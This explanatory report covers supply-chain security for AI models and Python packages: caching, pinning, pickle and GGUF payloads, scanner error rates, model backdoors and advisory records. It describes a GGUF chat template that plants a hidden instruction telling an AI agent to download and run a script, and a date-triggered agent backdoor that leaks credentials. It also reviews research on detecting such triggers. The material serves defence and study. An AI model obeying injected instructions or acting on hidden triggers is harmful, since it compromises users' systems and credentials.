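# Disclosure and retroactive blocking of AI models and packages found to be flawed after adoption

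## How models and packages reach production

Most software depends on components that other people wrote. An *artifact* is any such component that a program downloads ready-made: a package of Python code, a trained machine-learning model, or a container image (a bundle of a program and everything it needs to run). Developers get artifacts from *public registries*, online services such as PyPI for Python packages, npm for JavaScript packages and Hugging Face for models. An artifact can pass every check before it goes into service and turn out months later to be malicious or vulnerable. Somebody then has to work out which versions have the flaw, tell the people who use them, take the artifact off the registry and deal with the copies that companies already hold. *Retroactive blocking* is part of that last task and means that a company's own server stops handing out an artifact it used to allow,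 because of new information.

The copies cause most of the difficulty. An artifact leaves one behind at nearly every stage between the registry and a production server.

### From the registry to a running server

Suppose a company runs a service that sorts customer reviews into positive and negative. Its artifacts include attrs, a small Python package, and lxyuan/distilbert-student, a sentiment classifier on Hugging Face with more than 655,000 downloads. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) uses the classifier as its main example. A security scanner had flagged the classifier as able to run code when loaded, but 449 GitHub repositories still referred to it.

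PyPI organizes what it hosts into projects, releases and files, according to a Python Enhancement Proposal on deletion rules. A project such as attrs contains releases, each with a version number such as 25.1.0, and each release contains one or more files. A file is either a wheel, which is ready to install, or a source distribution, which the installer may have to build first. Hugging Face keeps each model as a Git repository, which is a folder with a recorded history. Every saved state of the folder is a commit with its own identifier, and "main" is a label that moves to the newest commit whenever the owner changes something.

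In many companies, the developer's computer sends its request to a *private repository* and never contacts either registry. The private repository is the company's own server, which downloads the artifact once, stores it, and serves that *cached copy* to everyone who requests it later. JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories* describes this arrangement for Artifactory, a commercial private repository. The developer sets one variable, and the Hugging Face software then contacts Artifactory instead of huggingface.co. If the developer doesn't specify a revision, Artifactory stores the latest version of the model under "main" with a timestamp and keeps earlier versions retrievable by their identifiers. A year of routine downloads can therefore leave several versions of one model on the server.

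The developer's own machine keeps a copy too. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* describes the layout on disk. One folder holds the files, another holds a view of the model for each commit, and a third records which commit "main" pointed to at the last download. A program finds a cached file by looking up the commit and then the file under it. The lookup takes place entirely on disk, so it still works if Hugging Face has since removed the model. pip, the standard installer for Python packages, also caches the wheels it has built.

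A build server then installs attrs, adds the company's own code and packs the result into a container image. It uploads the image to an image registry, and each production server downloads it from there. The registry and every production server now have copies of attrs, so the program starts without contacting PyPI.

The company can put the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) inside the image or have the program download them when it starts. Nguyen and colleagues found 185 packages, most of them container images, from GitHub repositories whose code refers to flagged models. One such repository, activepieces, refers to the sentiment classifier. The study searched source code for model names, so its count does not separate images that hold the weights from images that download them. In a *takedown*, the public registry removes or disables an artifact. An image with the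 weights inside then keeps working, but one that downloads them fails at its next start unless some cache still has the model.

Finally, the running process has read both artifacts into memory and can keep using them even after an administrator deletes the files.

### Versions, hashes and lock files

A version number is a name that the publisher chooses, while a *hash* is a short string that a program computes from a file's bytes. In practice, any change to the bytes changes the hash. Anyone who has recorded the hash can check that a file is the same as before, whatever its name or source. Git also identifies each commit by a hash of the recorded state.

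Developers *pin* a dependency by fixing it to one exact version, commit or file hash, and some of these are stricter than others. Stufft (2015), in *Closing the Delete File + Re-upload File Loophole*, announced that PyPI would no longer accept a filename that a project had used before, even if the owner had deleted the file. Publishers could then no longer replace the file behind a filename, but they could still add new files to an old release. An attacker with a stolen publishing token could have added a malicious wheel to a release several years old, and a developer who had pinned only the version number might have installed it.

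PyPI closed this gap in July 2026 by rejecting new files for releases more than two weeks old, as described in *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026). The administrators knew of no attack that had used the gap, but they had returned to the question in March after attackers compromised the popular packages LiteLLM and Telnyx. The rule also restricts honest publishers. A database query in the discussion *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* found that, over about a year, 1,295 projects had added a file to a release at least 14 days after creating it. PyPI advises users not to rely on the new behaviour yet, since no standard defines it.

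According to Hugging Face's *Cache-system reference*, a request that names no revision gets "main" by default, so the same line of code can load different files on different days. Naming a specific commit prevents this.

A real service has many dependencies, including the dependencies of its dependencies, and a *lock file* records the pins for all of them. The Python Packaging User Guide's *pylock.toml Specification* defines a standard format, which Python has had since April 2025. Its worked example includes an entry for attrs 25.1.0 with the exact filename, the upload time (25 January 2025), the size (63,152 bytes) and a SHA-256 hash, the type the specification recommends. An installer has to fetch that file and check it against the recorded size and hash. It may look for the file at another address, but it must not pick a different wheel because the first is missing.

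pip can enforce hashes without such a file. In the mode that pip's *Secure installs* describes, one hash in the list of requirements makes hashes compulsory for every package, including indirect dependencies, because an attacker needs only one unprotected entry. The hash that PyPI itself sends along with a download does not count. Anyone able to tamper with the file on its way could tamper with that hash as well.

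Hash checking confirms that a file is the same one the developer locked. If the file was malicious when it was locked, every later installation fetches the same malicious file and the hash still matches. pip's documentation recommends hash checking as a labour-saving alternative to a private server of approved packages, but notes that it does nothing for availability. When PyPI withdraws a file, a locked build with no other source fails. A private repository with a cached copy can keep serving the file, which is useful during an outage but dangerous after a takedown.

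### Artifacts that run code when a program loads them

Developers expect a package's code to run when they use it, but installing a package can also run code. This happens because pip builds a source distribution by executing scripts that come with it. A developer can avoid this by restricting pip to wheels, though the package's code still runs as soon as the program imports it.

Model files can also carry malicious code, even though weights are only numbers, because many PyTorch models still circulate in *pickle*, Python's traditional format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and the loading program carries them out in order. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that one instruction imports a function by name and another, REDUCE, calls it with arguments taken from the file. Ordinary files use these instructions to rebuild the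 arrays of weights, but an attacker can use them to import `exec`, the Python function that runs text as code, and pass it any code they choose. In Hugging Face's demonstration, the altered file prints a taunt and then loads its data as normal. If the added code had printed nothing, the victim would have seen a working model. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) still described the use of pickle by major machine-learning frameworks as pervasive.

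Some models also come with Python files that define their architecture. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, runs these files only if the developer sets `trust_remote_code=True`. Hugging Face's *Loading models* recommends that developers who use this setting also name a specific commit, since the model's owner could otherwise change the code after they had read it. However, until Hugging Face's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`* changed the library in June 2026, it treated folders on the local disk as trusted and ran custom text-generation code from them without the setting. These included folders containing previously downloaded models.

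Hugging Face created the *safetensors* format to keep executable code out of weights files. According to the Safetensors documentation, a file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each tensor (an array of numbers) with its data type, shape and position, and the numbers follow, so the file contains no instructions for the loader to run. Safetensors was the default format on the Hub by April 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), but files in older formats remain. Nguyen and colleagues examined 24 *derivative models* that other people had made by fine-tuning the sentiment classifier (training it further on new data). Four had moved to safetensors, and the others kept the older `.bin` format.

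*GGUF* is a format for running models with llama.cpp and related programs. According to the specification from ggml, the software library behind it, a single file holds named metadata values, then descriptions of the tensors, then the tensor data. The metadata can include a chat template, which arranges a conversation into the text layout the model was trained on. NobodyWho, a project for running models locally, explains that this template is a script in the Jinja2 language, which the program that loads the model has to run.

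In April 2026 CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, warned that SGLang, a server for language models, ran these scripts without a sandbox. An attacker could put Python code in the template of a GGUF file, and the code would run on the server when a request reached SGLang's reranking function, which orders documents by relevance. CERT/CC had received no reply or patch from SGLang's maintainers. The Hacker News (2026) noted that developers had already fixed flaws of the same class in llama_cpp_python and vLLM, two other programs for running models. A GGUF file that is harmless in one program can therefore let an attacker take over the machine when another program opens it.

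### Why a check at download is not enough

Private repositories can apply rules when models and packages enter. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* gives two such rules for the company's own product. One blocks any Hugging Face model unless the Hub's security scan is complete and its result is "SAFE". The other uses file extensions to block pickle files and several other types, including GGUF.

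A scan can detect only what the scanner recognises at the time. Hugging Face says its scanner is not foolproof, and early in 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models with malicious code that the Hub had not marked as unsafe. According to CyberScoop, the models were probably compressed in an unexpected format, and the scanning tool Picklescan also had trouble with broken pickle files. Picklescan checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous content, whereas Python's loader executes each instruction as it reads it. Malicious instructions near the start of a broken file would have run before the loader reached the damage. Hugging Face removed the models soon after ReversingLabs reported them on 20 January.

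A company with Cloudsmith's first rule could have admitted those models on 19 January and used a matching hash to prove on the 21st that they had not changed. The only change was in what people knew about them. Better scanners will catch more flaws before admission, but no scanner can match a file against a flaw that nobody has found. Banning whole formats is more reliable because it does not depend on recognising the particular payload, but it does not protect against a mistake in the program that reads the permitted format. Companies therefore need to re-examine stored copies as new findings come in.

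### The timeline and exposure time

The history of a flawed artifact has eight main events. The days below are from a hypothetical case in which a company adopts a malicious package that steals passwords and access keys.

| Event | Day | What it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | 0 | Nothing; anyone can download the package |
| Adoption by the company | 2 | Nothing; the private repository stores a copy and the program runs it |
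| Discovery of the flaw | 9 | Nothing yet, since only the finder knows |
| Disclosure | 10 | Users' ignorance; they can start looking for copies |
| Withdrawal by the registry | 10 | New downloads from the public registry |
| Block in the private repository | 12 | New downloads from the company's server |
| Removal of the last running copy | 30 | Execution of the malicious code |
| Replacement of stolen credentials | 33 | The attacker's use of the stolen passwords and keys |

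*Exposure time* is the time during which people can still obtain or run a flawed artifact, and it can differ from place to place. The public registry offered this package for 10 days, from day 0 to day 10. The company's own server also offered it for 10 days, from day 2 to day 12, including two days after the takedown. The company's servers ran it for 28 days. The company would learn little about its own exposure from a report that the registry "removed the package within ten days", although the report would be correct.

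The order can differ. A company may block a package before the registry acts, and a registry may never remove a version with an ordinary vulnerability. A *cooldown*, a rule against using very new releases, delays adoption, sometimes until after the flaw is discovered. The removal on day 30 may not end use of the package, because starting an old container image can bring it back.

Credentials stolen through a flawed package work until someone replaces them, even after the package is removed. An attacker who copied a password on day 2 can still log in with it on day 31, when no server runs the package any more.

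## Malicious code, vulnerabilities and flaws in a model's behaviour

A company that uses a flawed model or package needs to know what kind of problem it has before it can decide whether to update a file, delete it or look for an intruder. If it ran a package that steals passwords, it has to replace its passwords, but few security warnings make the response that clear. A registry may mark a model "unsafe" because someone built it to steal data, or only because its file format can hold code. Other models learned something harmful in training, and their files look normal.

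### Four kinds of finding

| Finding | What proves it | Can a fixed version exist? | Does past use mean assuming a break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious artifact: someone built or altered it to do harm | Harmful code in the artifact, or harmful actions when it runs | Not from the attacker, though a hijacked project may have clean releases | Yes, if the code ran |
| Vulnerable artifact: an honest one with a defect that attackers can exploit | A working demonstration of the defect | Yes, usually as a new release | No, unless there are signs that someone exploited it |
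| Risky format: an honest model in a format that can carry code | The format alone | Yes, the same weights in a safer format | No |
| Learned flaw: harmful behaviour that training left in the weights | An input that reliably produces the behaviour | Perhaps, after retraining | Only if the model could act on other systems |

Ali (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Report*, loaded two files from the Hugging Face repository cgruzicka/test-lora-weights in a controlled environment. They started a command shell, read sensitive data and connected to outside servers. This is good proof that the files were malicious, because loading a model's weights requires none of these actions. Such code acts as soon as it runs, so anyone who has run it should assume their system has been broken into. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer,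 gave this advice about an imitation of an OpenAI release that installed password-stealing software on Windows. The advice was for people who had run one of the repository's scripts, since downloading the files did not start anything.

A vulnerable artifact does no harm until somebody exploits it. HiddenLayer's *Security Advisory* describes a 2025 flaw in Keras, a library for building neural networks. One part of Keras loaded model data with PyTorch's protection against pickle code switched off, so a crafted model file could run commands on the user's machine. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) demonstrated other flaws in Keras and in Skops, another machine-learning library, with model files that opened a command shell. A library's maintainers can fix such a flaw in a new release. A company that used the old release for a year has no reason to assume a break-in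 unless it also opened a crafted file. That file would itself be malicious, so one incident can involve both a vulnerable library and a malicious file, which need separate remedies.

The evidence for a risky format is much weaker, because it concerns what a file could contain. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found models that rely on pickle in 929 of them, including models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. For one kind of scanner warning about code in model files, Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT TCHST 301* recommends switching to a format such as safetensors or, failing that, telling the model's creator about the failed scan, and neither step treats the creator as an attacker.

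A model can have a learned flaw even if its file contains no code. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent (a language model that can use tools) with a *hidden trigger* in its weights. If the system date is in 2026, the agent sends out credentials, but the user sees the same reply as in any other year. Planting such a trigger is malicious, but the flaw belongs in a separate category from malicious code because the evidence for it comes from experiments on the model's behaviour and there may be no reliable repair.

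### The Mir2k and timdedid models

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reported a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan, on 26 November 2026, found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid. The models had 2,428 downloads by the following day. The "victims" in the headline are these downloads, and one person can download a model several times or never run it. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out that nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

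Mir2k uploaded two models on 22 and 24 November, each with a Windows program stored after the weights. Programs such as llama.cpp read only the parts of a GGUF file that its header lists, so they ignored the extra bytes and the models worked normally. The hidden program could steal saved browser passwords, record keystrokes and give the attacker remote control. The models' chat-template scripts were clean until 26 November, when Mir2k replaced them with versions that made the model begin every reply with a command. Running this command would unpack and start the hidden program, but loading the model alone would not.

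The three timdedid models had no such program. When a user's message contained a common phrase, their template added a false system instruction that the user could not see. This instruction directed an AI agent to download a script and run it. The attack could succeed only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose remains unknown.

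All five are malicious artifacts, although they don't look like the usual examples. Qin and colleagues class GGUF with safetensors as a format that holds data instead of code, and neither attack needed a bug in the program that loaded the model. The timdedid models seem closest to a learned flaw, since an innocent phrase sets off bad behaviour. However, their trigger is in a script that anyone can read, so it is far easier to find and remove than one in the weights. Düzgün's tool gguf-radar can rebuild a GGUF file without the hidden material and leave the weights unchanged, but this doesn't show whether weights from an account that distributes malware can be trusted.

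Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November has the password-stealing Windows program but not the command that starts it. A tester who ran that earlier revision would have seen ordinary replies, but the revision already looks like preparation for an attack. A language model has no use for such a program, and Mir2k had tried to conceal it. One copy had about half a megabyte of filler after it, and the other was compressed so that scanners would not recognise it. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the account had also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected to appear soon.

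The earlier revision was therefore malicious from the first upload. A company should block both revisions, because blocking only the one with the altered template would leave the program on its server. Loading the earlier copy is still no reason to assume a break-in, but running the command is. ThreatRoundup advises users to treat a computer as compromised if they find certain files the program leaves behind. KIberblick adds that finding no traces doesn't prove that nothing happened.

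Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, though a copy of one model survived on Ollama, another service for distributing models.

### Models that break the host's rules

*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the takedown was for a breach of Hugging Face's content policy. The policy also applies to models that do not harm the people who run them. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a version of the open-weight language model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Hugging Face removed it in early October. *Abliteration* alters the part of a model's internals that makes it refuse requests. The policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code.

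None of the four findings fits this model. It works as its creator describes, and its lack of refusals is deliberate, so there is nothing to repair. A company that used it has no reason to suspect a break-in, but may have other reasons to stop using it, including its own rules on what staff can do with AI. If somebody had secretly removed the refusals and passed the model off as the original, a company that put it in front of customers would have a model with a learned flaw.

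It is hard to tell from outside how Hugging Face decides which models to forbid. The creator of the removed model still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the platform in November, and other developers openly advertised theirs for cyberattacks. The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed only one. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 12,360 Hugging Face repositories associated with removing safeguards, of which 8,164 held compressed copies. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, argues that the process merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Hugging Face's policy depends on what a model is designed for, and often the best evidence of that is the name and description its creator chose. The company can therefore remove one model and keep another with nearly the same abilities.

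A company that holds a copy of a model or package needs more information than "removed for breaching the content policy", which could refer to a password-stealing program or to a model whose description the host disliked.

### A popular model with a pickle warning

The sentiment classifier from the start of this report has a warning about its pickle file. Nguyen and colleagues call the classifier vulnerable, as they do all 16,977 flagged models in their study, but they do not describe any harmful code in it. Their list also includes Ultralytics/YOLO11, an object-detection model from which other people have derived 100 models.

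Qin and colleagues examined YOLO11's file, which scanners flag because it imports `getattr`, a standard Python function that looks up part of an object by name. An attacker can use `getattr` to reach a dangerous function, but YOLO11 uses it to find the method that runs its detection layer. In March of the previous year, JFrog (2025) had traced a warning on a harmless test file to the same call. YOLO11 is therefore a benign model in a risky format. The published evidence supports the same conclusion about the sentiment classifier, though only an inspection of its pickle instructions could settle this.

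Researchers' own labels can be wrong too. One collection of malicious models included a sentiment model, twitter-roberta-base-sentiment. Qin and colleagues inspected the file, ran it in isolation and found nothing harmful. Ali and Case (2026) reached the same conclusion in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*.

### What file scanners can establish

Most scanners read a model file without running it and look for instructions that import suspicious functions. ModelScan uses a list of forbidden functions and Fickling a list of permitted ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two. Qin and colleagues tested these scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle-based models. The error rates below cover only the files that each scanner could read.

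| Scanner | Files it could read | Harmless files it flagged | Malicious files it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

DITTO traces how the file would use each suspicious function, without executing it, and then has a language model judge the trace, which is why it can clear YOLO11 when the other three cannot. But its scores come from its developers' own benchmark and depend on the language model used. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small older model, substituted, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, most of them demonstrations that did no real damage.

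Accuracy figures for even an established scanner can vary enormously between studies. Fickling caught nearly every malicious file it could read in Qin and colleagues' test, but Ali and Case found that it missed 82 of 84 malicious files. Most of the malicious files in the two tests came from the same collection, so the teams probably ran the tool or interpreted its output differently. Buyers have reason to be cautious about any single accuracy figure.

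On a public registry, nearly all warnings are false alarms because malicious models are so rare. Ali and Case ran four scanners on 10,000 models. At least one scanner flagged 565 of them, and manual inspection confirmed 8 as malicious. At that rate, even a scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless models would raise about 100 false alarms for every 8 real cases. JFrog reported that more than 96% of the models Hugging Face marked "unsafe" for their pickle files were false alarms. JFrog sells a competing scanner and had an interest in a high number, but Qin and colleagues later found something similar. In their sample of popular repositories, all 21 model files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" were harmless.

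This also makes large totals hard to interpret. The Next Web (2026) reported that the security company Protect AI had found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 Hugging Face models. That is a count of warnings, and one model can produce many. False alarms also do harm when users learn to ignore warnings. The cgruzicka model already had an "unsafe" label when Ali reported it, but anyone could still download it.

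Scanners also miss real attacks. JFrog described a model that Hugging Face's checks marked safe although it downloaded and loaded a second, malicious model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a model that a different attacker published in November 2026, which had no weights, stole credentials and drew no warning. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* tells customers that JFrog's scanner and Hugging Face's can each flag models that the other marks safe.

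Another approach is to run the model in isolation and record what it does to the computer. Ali and Case built such a system, ModelShield, and tested it on 252 harmless and 84 supposedly malicious files. It raised no false alarms but missed 37 of the 84. In most of those cases the code ran but only did something harmless, such as printing a message. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports similar precision with another system, which flagged 23 of 77,974 Hugging Face models. The researchers confirmed all 23 by hand, but this doesn't show how many malicious models the system missed.

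In a larger search, ModelShield found 41 malicious models among 105,000 recent uploads to Hugging Face. One of them gave an attacker remote control of any machine that loaded it, and Hugging Face's scanners had missed it for three days and 108 downloads. PickleScan detected 56% of the 41, but this comparison favours ModelShield because the 41 are all models that ModelShield detected. On the sample of 10,000 models, ModelShield caught 5 of the 8 malicious models that manual inspection had confirmed.

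Running a model shows only what happens during the test. ModelShield works on Linux and would probably have judged the Mir2k files safe, because their Windows program starts only after a person runs a command. ThreatRoundup says antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on those files. Düzgün found them by looking for the two things the attack required: unused bytes at the end of the file and hidden instructions in the template.

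A positive scan can show that a file contains a particular instruction, and a recorded run can show what the instruction did, but a clean result proves much less.

### Hidden triggers in the weights

File scanners are of little use against learned flaws, because training stores a hidden trigger in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, leaving no suspicious import to find. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that models with hidden triggers can also pass standard safety evaluations, since the trigger may be as ordinary as the current year in the system prompt.

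Researchers have therefore begun to examine the model's internal activity. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one method on a version of Llama 2 that repeats a hostile sentence when a prompt begins with a certain deployment marker. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest among suspected triggers, but none of them set off the behaviour. An investigator with this result would have a strong lead but no demonstration of harm.

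*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews a Microsoft scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger. Microsoft evaluated it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner has no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that vary with context. Other researchers have trained simple detectors that recognise when a model is about to misbehave, even without knowing the trigger. These were almost perfectly accurate on models built for the experiment, but an attacker who knew about a detector might train a model to evade it.

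A trigger does not prove malice, so an investigator has to show what the trigger does as well as that it exists. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a model with a harmless trigger planted in its first stage of training. A short Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French.

Repair is uncertain even after a successful demonstration. *Compositional Threat Analysis* concludes that ordinary safety fine-tuning doesn't reliably clean a model, although specialised methods can lower the risk. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that one model can hold several triggers and that they can survive further fine-tuning. Removing one trigger therefore doesn't show that the model is clean, and a derivative model may inherit any that remain.

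The risk from past use depends mainly on what the model had access to. If it could only write text, a company can review that text. With an agent like the one in *SilentCall*, old conversations would look normal even if credentials had leaked, so the company would need records of the agent's tool calls and network connections. Without those records, it should replace every credential the agent could reach.

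## Reporting a flaw and recording which versions it affects

A company usually learns about a flaw in a model or package from an outsider. Someone has to find the flaw, tell the right people and publish a record precise enough for software to match against the copies on the company's server. Researchers and software makers have established practices for handling ordinary vulnerabilities. Malware requires a different order of steps, and for models, people have not yet settled even what to record.

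### From a private report to a public advisory

In *coordinated disclosure*, the person who finds a vulnerability tells the software's maker privately and withholds the details until users can protect themselves. The policy that OpenAI (2025) published for its own products is typical. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within three business days, and its security team tries to confirm the flaw and judge its severity. Both sides keep the report confidential while the team works on a fix, and they agree on a publication date once a fix or a good enough workaround exists. OpenAI then publishes an *advisory*, a record that names the flaw and the versions it affects. Users learn of the flaw from the advisory or from tools that read it.

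The period of silence, or embargo, is useful because attackers can use a published vulnerability as instructions, while users without a fix may only be able to protect themselves by switching the software off. An embargo becomes harder to justify over time, since attackers may find the flaw themselves, and it is no longer justified if the maintainers never answer. CERT/CC got no answer about the template flaw in SGLang, the language-model server, and made the flaw public without a patch.

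Maintainers who don't answer may have too much to read. In July 2026 the CVE Program (2026), which gives public identifiers to vulnerabilities, held a forum on using AI to find them. Speakers said open-source maintainers were receiving more duplicates and false alarms, often in AI-written reports so long that a genuine finding was hard to assess. The speakers asked researchers to send short reports with a demonstration, a test and, if possible, a proposed patch.

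### Why malware changes the order

A malicious package has no honest author to fix it, and the attacker already knows how it works. Keeping the discovery private therefore protects users only if it helps the registry act. The finder first reports the package to the registry, which confirms the report and stops downloads before the advisory is published.

PyPI's *Incident Report* describes such a case from March 2026, when attackers used a stolen token to publish two malicious releases of LiteLLM, a Python library for calling language models. Users sent 13 reports through PyPI's malware button, and PyPI quarantined the project about two and a half hours after the upload. The advisory followed later that day. PyPI also worked with the project's maintainers to replace tokens and remove the releases, a step that doesn't apply when an attacker created the package.

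Confirming a report still takes judgement. According to PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report*, in 2023 an administrator inspected the reported code and the history of the package and its publisher before removing anything. The four administrators dealt with most reports within about eight hours. After they moved to a shared inbox, they answered 80% within an hour, although that figure is based on only 31 conversations. PyPI has since given extra weight to reports from trusted reporters, and these reports can trigger a quarantine without waiting for an administrator.

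A registry can't act on every scanner alert. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites false-alarm rates of 15% to 30% for existing detectors of malicious PyPI packages. Three leading tools flagged gen_wrappers, a harmless package that fetches and encodes images, because it makes many of the same calls as gmgeoip, which sends system information to a stranger. Removing gen_wrappers would have broken any build that depended on it.

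Researchers have reasons to wait for the registry before they publish. A mistaken accusation can damage an honest project, and publicity may prompt a real attacker to change servers or use stolen passwords sooner. But people keep installing the package during the wait. The malicious LiteLLM releases were downloaded more than 119,000 times while they were available, or nearly 800 times a minute. A takedown also may not remove copies on mirrors, and it doesn't help people who have already run the code, who need to know to replace their credentials.

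When a package is popular and the evidence against it is clear, there is a strong case for publishing the finding within hours, even if the registry hasn't acted. The finder loses little by alerting the registry first, because an administrator can quarantine the package before the investigation is complete and can lift the quarantine later. Waiting makes more sense when the evidence is ambiguous and few people use the package.

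### The records that blocking tools read

To block a package reliably, a repository tool needs a structured record with the package name and a list of affected versions, not just a news story. Several public systems supply these records.

The broadest system for recording vulnerabilities is *CVE* (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which gives each one an identifier such as CVE-2026-35029. The programme authorises software makers, researchers and other organisations to assign the identifiers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require each record to include a description, a public reference and at least one product that is or may be affected. The rules recommend naming a fixed version but do not require it. An authorised organisation must publish the record within 72 hours of disclosing an identifier.

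CVE records are often hard to match with a particular package. A Red Hat speaker at the July forum blamed inconsistent product names and incomplete identifiers, which force companies to check by hand whether a warning applies to them. The US National Vulnerability Database used to fill many of these gaps by adding severity scores and product data. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the database would move unprocessed entries from before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, except for vulnerabilities already known to be under attack. It would also stop routinely adding its own severity score when the record's issuer had supplied one. Tools that need this database's data before they block anything may therefore wait indefinitely.

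*OSV* (Open Source Vulnerabilities) is a record format and a database run by Google. Its records are designed for automatic matching, so they use the registry's own package names and version numbers. The Python community publishes its advisories in this format under identifiers beginning with *PYSEC*. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, uses it to catalogue malicious packages under identifiers beginning with *MAL*.

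An ordinary vulnerability in LiteLLM, PYSEC-2026-2597, has a nearly complete record of this kind. A setting let any logged-in user change the server's configuration and run Python code on it. OSV's *LiteLLM* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.7 out of 10, lists the matching CVE and GitHub identifiers, and names 1.83.0 as the fixed version. A tool can use this record to warn about an old version and recommend a new one.

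### PYSEC-2026-2, field by field

The advisory for the LiteLLM malware is PYSEC-2026-2. OSV's *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) contains the full record.

| Field | Content | Use |
|---|---|---|
| `id` | PYSEC-2026-2 | Identifies the advisory in alerts and logs |
| `summary` and `details` | A description of the malware, with advice to replace credentials and isolate affected systems | Guides the people who respond |
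| `aliases` | MAL-2026-2144 | Lets a tool merge two records of the same incident |
| `published` and `modified` | 24 March 2026, 16:15 UTC; 25 March, 16:45 UTC | Shows whether a stored copy of the record is current |
| `references` | Two links to the malicious code, a bug report and three articles | Helps investigators check the claim |
| `package` | litellm, on PyPI | Matches the name of a stored package |
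| `ranges` | Introduced in 1.82.7; last affected 1.82.8 | Matches any version between the two |
| `versions` | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | Matches exact versions |
| `database_specific` | The location of the original file | Lets readers trace the record |
| `schema_version` | 1.7.5 | Tells software how to read the record |
| `credits` | A reporter, a coordinator and an analyst | Acknowledges their work |

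The package name and version list in the record are enough for blocking. But the record has no severity score, so a rule that blocked only packages with a score above 7 would have admitted the credential-stealing releases in March. It also has no CVE identifier, so a tool that reads only CVE records would have missed them.

The record also names no fixed version. It gives 1.82.8 as the last affected release, which implies that later releases are free of this malware but doesn't present any of them as a fix. The security company Safety has two entries for the incident, with different advice. *Malicious code in litellm (PyPI)* (2026), which draws on the OpenSSF record, recommends removing the malicious versions immediately. The "How to Fix" section of *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) recommends updating to the latest non-vulnerable version. Another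 part of that entry mentions replacing credentials, but a team that follows only the suggested fix could close the alert while the attacker still has its passwords.

Duplicate entries like these are hard to avoid when the aliases are incomplete. GitHub's advisory for the same malware, which GCVE (2026) reproduces, links to PYSEC-2026-2, but the PYSEC record doesn't list the GitHub identifier. A tool that relies on that record's aliases may therefore count one incident twice.

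The linked OpenSSF record has information that PYSEC-2026-2 lacks, but it also has gaps. CIRCL's *Malicious code in litellm (PyPI)* (2026), a copy kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, shows that the record combines two sources. Google's security team had listed both versions, while OpenSSF's automated analysis had flagged only 1.82.8. A company relying on the automated finding alone would have left 1.82.7 on its server. The record also has a machine-readable field containing the domain that received the stolen data. A second domain, from which the malware fetched further instructions, appears only in the prose of PYSEC-2026-2, so a search of network logs based on the OpenSSF field would miss it.

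The OpenSSF record has a publication time of 11:15 UTC on 24 March, but the collection first imported information about the malware at 22:11. The earlier time probably comes from the automated analysis, so it is a poor measure of how soon blocking tools could have used the record.

The description and the evidence also differ on how the malware started. According to PyPI's report, it ran on installation, but according to the advisory's description, it ran when a program imported any part of LiteLLM. The advisory's links point to a different mechanism in each release. In 1.82.7 the code was in a file belonging to LiteLLM's proxy server, and in 1.82.8 it was in a `.pth` file, which Python can execute every time it starts. Someone who installed 1.82.8 but never used LiteLLM might therefore still have run the malware, so the description is not enough to rule out a break-in.

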